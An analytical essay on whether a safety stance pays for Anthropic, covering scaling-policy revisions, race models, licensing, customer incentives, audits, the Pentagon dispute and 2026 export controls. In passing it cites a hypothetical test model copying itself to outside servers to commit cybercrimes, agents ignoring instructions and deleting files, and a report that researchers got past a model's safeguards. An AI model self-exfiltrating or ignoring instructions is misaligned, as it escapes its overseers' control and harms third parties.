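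| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A highly capable model here means one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Anthropic does not promise to delay when a close rival is less careful, which is the situation that worries people most. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, and in November it delayed a training run without waiting for its rivals to do the same. If it justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that other labs pose similar risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision.

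Some readers thought this was a serious retreat. One commenter discussing the forum post *responsible scaling policy v3* called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that Anthropic had clearly presented the original as unconditional. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the abandoned commitments include one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, supported the change and thinks such specific promises were a mistake.

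The racing models give each side some support. A firm promise can slow rivals, but only if they believe it. Anthropic's board could always rewrite its promise, so rivals had little reason to rely on it even before 2026. Conditional promises can also work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can restrain each other if each matches the pace of safety research as long as the other does, and races if the other stops.

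But Anthropic's second promise applies only if there is strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model, so one secretive or careless lab is enough to release Anthropic from it. The revision makes Anthropic less likely to fall behind by keeping an old promise, and it also makes Anthropic's policy alone less likely to slow anyone else.

### The race to the top

Anthropic also hoped that its policy would lead other companies to compete on safety. Anthropic (2026) claimed some success when it announced the revision. It wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the original policy, and that some companies introduced filters like its own to block help with biological weapons. It also credited such frameworks with helping to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

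OpenAI published its safety framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This timing fits the idea that Anthropic's example influenced them, but it was not the only influence. The British government had asked labs to publish their safety policies for its AI summit in November 2023, and at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Labs might have written them without Anthropic's example, though probably later or in a different form.

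The measures that spread were also fairly cheap. Anthropic reports that, acting alone, it could introduce its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons "at reasonable costs", and it later reduced the computing power its filters need to about 1%. It expects later safeguards to be much harder. For example, it cites a finding by the research institute RAND that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

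When safety requires more resources, competition from less careful rivals can lower standards. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic made a similar argument when it revised its own framework ten months later.

Fudenberg and Koh note that after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. This shows that one leader can change what others say in public, and perhaps what they expect of each other, but it is not evidence that any of them trained a model more slowly.

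Critics of Anthropic think that a cautious lab at the frontier speeds up the race, even if it also raises standards. The models show how this could happen. Gan finds that adding a third lab to a race between two raises the share of computing power used for research from 11% to 50%, and the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. The calculation assumes that all the labs are identical, so it leaves out any benefit from the third lab being more cautious. But a careful lab is still a strong competitor for the others, and it may attract investors who would not have backed its rivals.

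Defenders can reply that without Anthropic, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made that company faster, or another new company might have taken Anthropic's place. The dispute therefore depends on whether a cautious lab adds a strong competitor to the race or replaces a less careful one. Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, so its effect on the pace of the field remains uncertain. There is better evidence that it helped spread frameworks and filters, but these do little to slow a lab down.

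### Would licensing choke AI?

Laws could solve a problem that voluntary promises don't, because they bind careless labs as well as careful ones. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, opposes making developers ask for permission. He argues that software advanced quickly because of "permissionless innovation", in which founders could start in a garage and sell a product without Washington's approval. In his view, heavily regulated industries innovate more slowly, and AI would too if companies needed a licence. He has also accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from new competitors.

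People who favour regulation reply that aviation and medicine grew under strict safety rules. The United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under a 1926 law. Industry leaders had asked for the law because they thought people were afraid to fly. American airlines carried fewer than 6,000 passengers in 1926 and about 173,000 in 1929. But aircraft were improving at the same time, and the government was paying airlines to carry mail. The example shows that an industry can grow quickly under licensing, but the airlines might have grown almost as quickly without it.

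Medicine is a closer test, because companies need approval for each risky new product. Ariel Dora Stern studied American medical devices in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (2017). The first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than the next company to do so. Stern estimated that this delay added at least 7% to the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to go first.

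This supports Sacks's points that prior approval can take months and can be hardest on newcomers. But the technology's novelty explained little of the delay, and approval became much faster after the regulator published clear guidelines. A government could therefore avoid some of the delay by explaining its requirements in advance.

A similar delay would matter far more in AI. Seven months is longer than one American lab's usual lead over another, so rivals could catch up while the leader waited for approval. That would hurt the leader badly, but it would also make being first less valuable, and in Gan's model the contest to be first drives much of the race.

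Rules that apply only to larger companies can also discourage companies just below the size threshold from innovating. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied this effect in France, where many labour laws apply only to companies with at least 50 employees, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023). Companies just below that size innovated less, apparently because growing would have brought new obligations. The researchers estimated that the laws reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.4%. The loss was in minor improvements, not radical inventions.

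These were labour laws, so we can learn little from them about how long a safety review takes. A frontier lab with billions of dollars in sales is also unlikely to stay small to avoid regulation. The two studies suggest that regulation does slow innovation, but how much depends heavily on its design. Sacks is right that a licence could cause serious delay, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that any safety law would severely slow AI progress.

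A race model reviewed by Jensen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In it, taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but only taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes an earlier model of this kind, in which careful developers are slower and face an extra cost, while a careless developer risks a disaster that harms only itself. A lab that bears all of its own risk already has a reason to be careful, so the case for binding rules is stronger when a disaster would harm everyone.

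Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is harder to test, because a lab may support rules for more than one reason. Bueno de Mesquita points out in the University of Chicago article that common rules can relieve firms of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A lab could sincerely want that relief and also welcome rules that burden its competitors, so the content of a law is better evidence than its supporters' motives.

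### Laws and pledges that leave speed alone

The main American laws on frontier AI don't require a licence. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The news site The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines will go up to $1 million for a first violation.

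Neither law seems likely to slow a frontier lab noticeably. The laws don't make labs wait for a regulator before training or releasing a model, so Sacks's case against licensing doesn't apply to them. The revenue threshold also exempts almost all start-ups. The largest labs already publish frameworks, so their extra work is mainly documents and reports, which a small staff can prepare while training continues. The maximum fine for a first violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

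For the same reason, these laws will not do much to restrain a race. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which makes their promises more credible than voluntary ones. But a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. Large developers must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These could help officials notice a lab with a hidden lead, but competitors don't see them, so they would still have reason to suspect one another.

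An agreement among the companies has the same gap. On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and have an independent board committee review the results. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

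Oversight that makes AI safer without limiting speed could accelerate capability progress. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs increase their research from 50% to 75%, because research has become less dangerous. This takes computing power away from customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, but it would be 4% with the same safety share and a common rule on research.

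A rule on speed would need government backing, partly because an agreement among labs to slow down could break competition law. American law also can't bind Chinese developers, who Amodei thinks are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Gan's common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47% if American labs could delay by at most 12 months, and to 6% if they could delay as long as they wanted.

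## Whether business customers pay for a safety reputation

Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, so its claim that a careful lab can succeed commercially depends on what businesses will pay for. The argument that safety pays for itself has three premises:

1. A business loses money when an AI model it uses fails.
2. Businesses can tell which suppliers' models are less likely to fail.
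3. They pay more for a safer model, or stay longer with its supplier.

If all three are true, safety brings in revenue. Safety is profitable only if that revenue exceeds what the lab spends or loses on it, which varies a great deal. A filter that uses 1% more computing power needs to attract very few customers to cover its cost. A six-week delay in training is much harder to make up for. If the delay leaves revenue 16% below what it would have been, the lab's reputation has to raise revenue by about 19% from that lower level to close the gap.

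### What buyers mean by safety

A business that asks for a safe model may want one that works reliably and protects its data. Anthropic's prospectus lists reasons a business might hold back from using Claude, including wrong answers delivered with confidence, changing limits on use, and the retirement of older models that a customer's work depends on (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). The customer bears most of the losses from these problems, so it has a clear reason to pay a supplier that avoids them.

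A business may also want a model that won't embarrass it in front of its customers. Cohere, which sells models to companies, describes two tests of "enterprise safety" in *Command A* (2025), neither related to weapons or loss of control. One checks whether a customer can make the model stricter or more permissive, and the other checks whether the model handles data about real people the same way when their demographic details change.

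Reducing the risk of a catastrophe is much harder to sell. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that harm a company's customers from those that harm third parties. Markets put some pressure on companies to prevent accidents that harm customers, because people pay less for a product they expect to hurt them, but much less pressure to prevent accidents that harm anyone else. A bank that buys from a careful lab is in almost as much danger from an engineered pandemic as one that buys from a careless lab, so it gains almost nothing by paying extra.

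Whether customers pay for safety depends more on who suffers the harm than on how large it is. In one of Trout's examples, a coding agent introduces a bug into a customer's main platform and causes widespread shutdowns. The customer would suffer much of this disaster and would pay to avoid it. In another example, a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits serious cybercrimes. No customer has used the model yet, so none can reward the lab for preventing this.

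Some safety research reduces both the risk that an agent deletes a customer's files and the risk that a more capable one escapes the lab's control, since either could happen when an agent ignores instructions. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, treats misbehaving models as an operational risk that grows as agents gain more autonomy and access to real systems. Customers may therefore pay for some of the work on loss of control even if they don't care about that danger. They have no similar reason to pay for delaying a training run or for better protecting a model's weights from theft.

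### How a supplier could profit from safety

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much safety a profit-seeking lab would provide. In the paper's scenario, one lab supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer service chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs but sometimes has accidents, such as giving a traveller unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency then loses money through fines or damage to its reputation. The lab is not liable, and its own reputation does not suffer.

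The companies make their decisions in four stages:

1. The lab chooses how much safety training to give the model, measured as a number of training examples, n.
2. It bargains with each agency separately over an access fee.
3. Each agency decides how many further examples, k, to add from its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, which determines their prices and profits.

An agency's cost for each sale is

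c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is how much poor safety training adds to it, and β is how quickly more examples reduce accidents. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the lab's general examples are less relevant to travel than the agency's own. If ρ is 0.5, the lab needs 3,600 examples to reduce accidents as much as 60 from the agency.

Each agency adds examples until one more would cost as much as it saves. This happens when k + n^ρ reaches

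k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of an example and A is how much an agency's profit falls when its costs rise. If β is 1 and bA/λ is 10,000, k_m is 100. If the lab has already provided the equivalent of 60 examples, the agency adds 40. If the lab has provided 100 or more, the agency adds none.

Competition affects the result through A. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Much of its gain is therefore a loss to other agencies, so competing agencies aim for more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With β at 1, two agencies with fairly different services (a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) aim for about 15% more than that. Five agencies with similar services (0.8) aim for about 91% more.

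A new competitor doesn't always make chatbots safer. At a similarity of 0.8, going from two agencies to five lowers the safety level each aims for by about 20%, because each agency sells less and so has less to gain from cutting the cost of a sale.

The lab's bargaining power gives it a share of what each agency gains from the model, so it can charge a higher access fee for a safer model. It can therefore earn money from safety even if nobody blames it for accidents. But it pays the whole cost of its safety training and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose that $10 million of training would save five agencies $4 million each, and that the lab can capture 40% of their savings. The lab would get back only $8 million, so it doesn't do the training, although it and the agencies together would gain $10 million. The agencies would be willing to pay more, but each bargains alone and nobody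 organizes them to do so. The lab recovers even less if it charges by the token, because the agencies use the model less when the price per token is higher.

Tsoy considers only smaller accidents that become steadily rarer with more data, not catastrophic risk. Tsoy also assumes that the agencies are alike, that AI does not let one of them drive out the others, and that more safety training never makes the chatbot less useful, though in practice it can cause needless refusals. The main version of the model has only one lab, so an agency that rejects the fee must do without AI. A real agency could turn to another lab, and the first lab could then charge only for being safer than that rival.

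Before they bargain over the fee, the agencies also know how much safety training the lab has done. Tsoy's result therefore supports the argument only if real buyers can tell how safe a model is.

### Telling safe suppliers apart

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that buyers can't tell how safe an AI model is. It compares AI to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers discount every seller's claims because they can't tell good products from bad ones. Suppose a safe model is worth $100 to a buyer, an unsafe one is worth $60, and half of all models are safe. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer about $80 for either. A lab that spends an extra $30 to make its model safe gets the same $80 as a lab that doesn't.

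Papakonstantinou and colleagues think that publishing test results can backfire on a lab. A company that documents its system's faults gives regulators, claimants and competitors a list of weaknesses, a risk it could avoid by saying little. Outsiders also have limited trust in disclosures that nobody has checked. Even professional investors find the risks hard to judge. In a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners that the paper cites, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

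Small tests don't help buyers much either. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) gave each model ten safety tests. Average scores differed by up to 34 points, but no model differed significantly from the others after a correction for the number of comparisons. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google were consistently in the top group. A buyer could use these results to avoid the weakest models, but not to choose between Claude and ChatGPT.

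The rarer the failures, the more tests a buyer needs to tell which of two models fails less often. If one model fails 5% of the time and the other 10%, the buyer must test each about 430 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, the buyer must test each about 23,500 times. A large company can notice frequent errors in its everyday work, but it can't learn from experience which lab is less likely to cause a rare disaster.

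A supplier's record can partly replace this missing information. Trout reviews economic models in which reputation leads companies to take more care, but the effect weakens when there are more competitors or their products are more alike. There are few frontier labs, which helps a careful one, but many of their products do similar work, which weakens the effect.

### Outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check labs' claims about safety and security. The auditors would see confidential material, such as training processes, internal models and records of decisions, and would publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. Companies already give financial auditors this kind of access. A lab that had taken expensive precautions could then prove it without publishing its secrets.

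The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more access and covers the whole company, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading labs to reach it soon. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. An audit today could therefore make a lab's claims more credible, but it could not rule out that the lab was misleading the auditors.

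An audit distinguishes a careful lab only if other labs refuse to be audited or do worse. Nvidia and five AI developers agreed to outside audits in the White House accord of September 2026. If all six pass, customers learn that each meets some standard but not which is safest. Published grades would be more useful to customers than a pass result alone.

Even good safety grades would not make an ordinary customer pay to protect strangers. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits from the labs they buy from, and to clarify which AI risks insurance covers. Both measures would bring in buyers with a reason to care about harm to third parties. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster wants to know how likely it is, and can charge a careful lab less. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, points out that American car insurers jointly fund an institute that publishes crash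 ratings. A few large insurers could organise this more easily than millions of drivers could.

### A shared reputation

Customers who can't tell labs apart may also blame all of them for one lab's accident. Trout expects that an AI disaster comparable to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage the whole industry's reputation. A shared reputation gives each lab an incentive to let the others pay for precautions.

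Suppose each of five labs can take a precaution that costs it $100 million and saves the industry $300 million in expected lost business, spread evenly across the five. A lab that acts alone gets back only $60 million, so it loses $40 million. If all five act, each pays $100 million and saves $300 million, which leaves it $200 million better off. But if only four act, the fifth saves $240 million and pays nothing. Each lab therefore does best by leaving the precaution to the others.

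The incentive to skip the precaution is weaker if customers can tell the labs apart. If the careful lab kept $150 million of the $300 million because customers knew it was less likely to have an accident, it would take the precaution whatever its rivals did. Common standards can also help. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

### Anthropic's revenue

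Rijo reports that Anthropic says businesses choose Claude partly because of the written rules about safety and honesty that it trains the model to follow. This suggests that Anthropic's managers think some customers care about safety, but it does not show how many would leave if the company became less careful.

Anthropic's sales have certainly grown fast. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, gives its revenue for 2023, 2025 and the first half of 2026, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) adds that revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 and then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter. The figures for 2024 and early 2026 in this table follow from theirs:

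| Period | Revenue | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind |
| 2024 | About $0.4 billion | |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | Anthropic launches Claude Code, its coding agent |
| January to March 2026 | About $4.8 billion | Anthropic withdraws the promise to pause |
| April to June 2026 | $11.5 billion | |
| July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion | Rivals' models improve |

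Low prices don't seem to explain the growth. According to Lorica, Anthropic took in about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing power and infrastructure in early 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2.08, even counting the cost of training new models.

The timing of Anthropic's revenue growth is evidence against the claim that business customers reward its firmest safety promise. The company made that promise when it had almost no revenue, and in the quarter after it withdrew the promise, revenue was 2.4 times as high as in the quarter before. The timing is of little help in judging whether customers reward a general impression of care, because many may never have read the policy, and Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon, which began to make news at about the same time, may have strengthened its reputation.

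### Safety or coding ability

The main rival explanation is that businesses came to Anthropic because Claude writes good software. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and the company's revenue grew twelvefold that year. Claude Code can't explain the growth of about ninefold in 2024, but programmers were already using Claude through other companies' coding tools that year.

Rijo reports that people who use Claude's enterprise version for work other than coding spend less than $75 a month on average. Even at $75, Anthropic would need about 7.5 million such users to earn a tenth of its third-quarter revenue. The figure doesn't include spending by businesses that build their own products on Claude, and some of those products have nothing to do with coding.

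Rolfes told Morningstar that Anthropic's next test in regulated industries, such as finance and healthcare, is to turn existing relationships into large, repeatable deployments. These industries have apparently not driven the company's growth so far. If customers mainly wanted safety, Anthropic should be strongest in them, because mistakes there are most dangerous.

Customers also respond quickly to better models. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that gives app developers access to models from many labs. When a lab released an improved model, demand for it rose quickly and settled within a few weeks. A reputation for safety takes years to build, so it can't explain such sudden changes. However, OpenRouter's customers disproportionately make programming tools and role-playing characters, and a hospital or bank would probably respond more slowly. Anthropic's slower growth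 in the third quarter also suggests that customers respond to model quality, since Mowshowitz connects it with a period when Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality.

Another OpenRouter study, *State of AI* (2026), found that models costing 10% less were used only about 0.5% to 0.7% more, so customers evidently care about something besides price. But expensive models are often better, and OpenAI's models were also expensive and heavily used, so the pattern is not specific to a lab known for safety.

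Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives Anthropic's early focus on business customers as another reason for its lead. A company that builds products businesses need, and has the staff to sell them, can win them as customers whatever its views on catastrophic risk.

Surveys give the safety explanation more support. In 2024, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures asked American companies why they had moved to a new model. Security and safety came first at 46%, just ahead of price at 44% and performance at 42%. But Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the answer. The survey also combined safety with security, so the 46% would include any company that worried only about data leaks.

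It is also hard to tell whether a safety reputation makes customers stay. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), using figures that also appear to come from Menlo, reports that only 11% of business teams changed their model provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. Yet Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. The shares could change this much with so little switching because businesses tend to add a second lab rather than replace the first. They can then move most of their work to the better model without leaving either supplier, so a low switching rate is weak evidence of loyalty.

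Safety and coding ability partly overlap as explanations for Claude's sales. A coding agent that makes fewer mistakes is both more capable and more reliable, and a customer who pays for it rewards both. Reputation may also matter before anyone compares models. A company's lawyers and security staff often have to approve a supplier, and they may be quicker to approve one known for caution. The engineers would then choose Claude for its code, but they could do so only because it had been approved. We can't tell from sales figures how often this happens.

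An experiment could measure how much business customers would pay for a lab's safety reputation. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) asked consumers to choose six times between two hypothetical AI plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. With enough of these choices, researchers can estimate how much extra people would pay for each feature. No one seems to have run a comparable experiment with business buyers. Researchers could vary a model's coding score, its error rate and the lab's audit grade separately to estimate how much buyers would pay for an improvement in each.

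## How the public, governments and staff respond to a safety stance

The polling organisation AP-NORC found that 64% of Americans, including majorities in both parties, think AI is developing too fast, while only 8% think it is developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) and found more negative than positive views in all five. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

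A careful lab gains resources from these opinions only if people act on them when they choose a chatbot, a candidate or an employer. Suppose 100 million people are choosing a chatbot, 64% of them think AI is moving too fast, and one in a hundred of those picks the most careful lab for that reason. That lab would gain 640,000 users. If each paid $20 a month, the lab would earn about $154 million a year from them, less than Anthropic earned in an average day in the third quarter of 2026.

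A careful lab might also weaken public support for the laws it asks for if it made people trust AI companies in general. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of a representative sample of Americans. People who trusted the government more were more likely to favour slowing AI down or banning some systems, but people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. This is only a correlation, and trust in AI companies as a group is poor evidence of whether people see any difference between Anthropic and OpenAI.

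### Two refusals

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the clearest case of a government reacting to a lab's safety stance. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department still gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

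Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each refusal. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he argued mainly that current models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. He accepted that such weapons might one day be needed and offered to help make them more reliable.

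The government denied wanting to do either of these things. According to DW, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military "has no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides therefore disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should decide. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would have a veto. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

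Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the military. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. Congress had created this power in 2010 to keep suppliers out of sensitive military systems if an adversary might use their products to sabotage those systems. Amodei said the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

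### The government's case and the court rulings

Emil Michael, a senior official at the department, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also accused the company of seeking an "approval role" in operational decisions and using the negotiations for publicity, and said its leaders had questioned how the military used Claude during active operations. The first claim would be serious if true, because a commander has good reason to worry about a supplier that might withdraw a tool halfway through a mission.

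Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no support for it. Once the military has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't see, alter or shut it down. The company had confirmed that it had no objection to the operation. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract, writing "I think we are very close here". Lin had blocked all three measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond first. She added that the department was free to buy its AI from someone else.

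A different court ruled nearly the opposite way on a parallel designation under another law. MeriTalk reports that the federal appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend that designation, which blocks defence contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. The judges described the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained" and did not want to manage the military's choice of AI during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, explains that the majority thought balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

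The rulings conflict partly because Lin examined whether the stated danger was real, while the appeals court left more of that judgment to Hegseth. Anthropic won a ruling in one court but still could not get the other designation removed, which is the important result for a lab's resources.

### What the refusals cost and what they brought in

The $200 million agreement is small for Anthropic, which earns that much in just over a day at its third-quarter rate. But by early March, the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and about ten other agencies had also cut off or suspended Claude. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

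Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50% to 100% and its total revenue in 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". It made this forecast while asking the judge for help, and Lin's injunction stopped most of the measures after 27 days, so nobody knows whether the forecast would have come true. Anthropic's total revenue more than doubled in the next quarter, so revenue from other customers more than replaced any it lost because of the measures.

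OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government broke with Anthropic, and took over at least some of the military work. In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei called the protections that OpenAI said it had negotiated "safety theater". If he was right, Anthropic's refusal mainly changed which company supplied the military. But if OpenAI's protections work, the dispute may have made the public and OpenAI pay more attention to the limits Anthropic wanted.

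Consumers reacted in Anthropic's favour. TechCrunch reported that Claude was the top free app in Apple's American App Store by 28 February, the day after the orders, and that Anthropic said daily sign-ups were breaking records. The dispute explains only part of the increase, because Claude had been rising for weeks, from outside the top 100 in late January, and Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl in early February. Many of the new users had free accounts, which use chips but bring in no money unless people later subscribe.

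Others in the industry supported Anthropic too. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the dangers of AI. Trade associations of government contractors feared that the government might treat their members the same way. This support may have helped Anthropic in court and with potential recruits, though it did not directly bring in revenue.

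*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* goes further and treats the refusal as good business. It notes that Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May, and argues that investors saw the dispute as evidence that customers could trust the company. The timing fits, but revenue growth over the same months could explain the increase on its own.

Publicity probably increased both Anthropic's losses and its gains from the two refusals. The refusals alone did not provoke the wider punishment. The department had accepted the same restrictions for two years, and officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after newspapers had covered the dispute. Anthropic would probably have lost the $200 million agreement even if it had refused quietly, because Hegseth wanted every AI contract to allow any lawful use. But the order to civilian agencies and the boycott of Anthropic's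 business are much harder to imagine without the publicity. Consumers could respond only because the refusals were public.

The government's need for strong models also limited the damage. In April Anthropic offered agencies access to Mythos Preview, and Amodei held talks with White House officials, which the company called productive. The National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to use the model. A lab with a weaker model would have been much less likely to be invited back after a public quarrel with the president.

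### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of the more capable Mythos 5 with safeguards for general use. Three days later the government required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the rule covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone. CNBC's report that the restriction halted Anthropic's activities for two weeks was too broad, since older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed on sale.

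The order followed a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told officials on the evening of 11 June that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. The next morning, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and at 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to do so. The formal letter arrived that evening.

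The government gave several reasons for the export controls. In the letter, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Officials were also reportedly worried about unauthorised Chinese access (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. A senior official described the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

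Anthropic replied that the method revealed only a few minor, known flaws that other companies' public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, agreed that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software ask every day. More than 80 security specialists and executives signed a letter supporting the company. Before the release, Anthropic had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the American government, a British government institute and others. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

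Outsiders can't fully judge the dispute, because the government has not published its evidence. The legal basis was at least unusual. Reuters quotes export specialists who doubted that the rules cover a model customers use remotely, since the company doesn't send it abroad. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control agency, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own assessment, not on a phone call. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to. Members of both parties criticised how his agency makes and enforces its rules.

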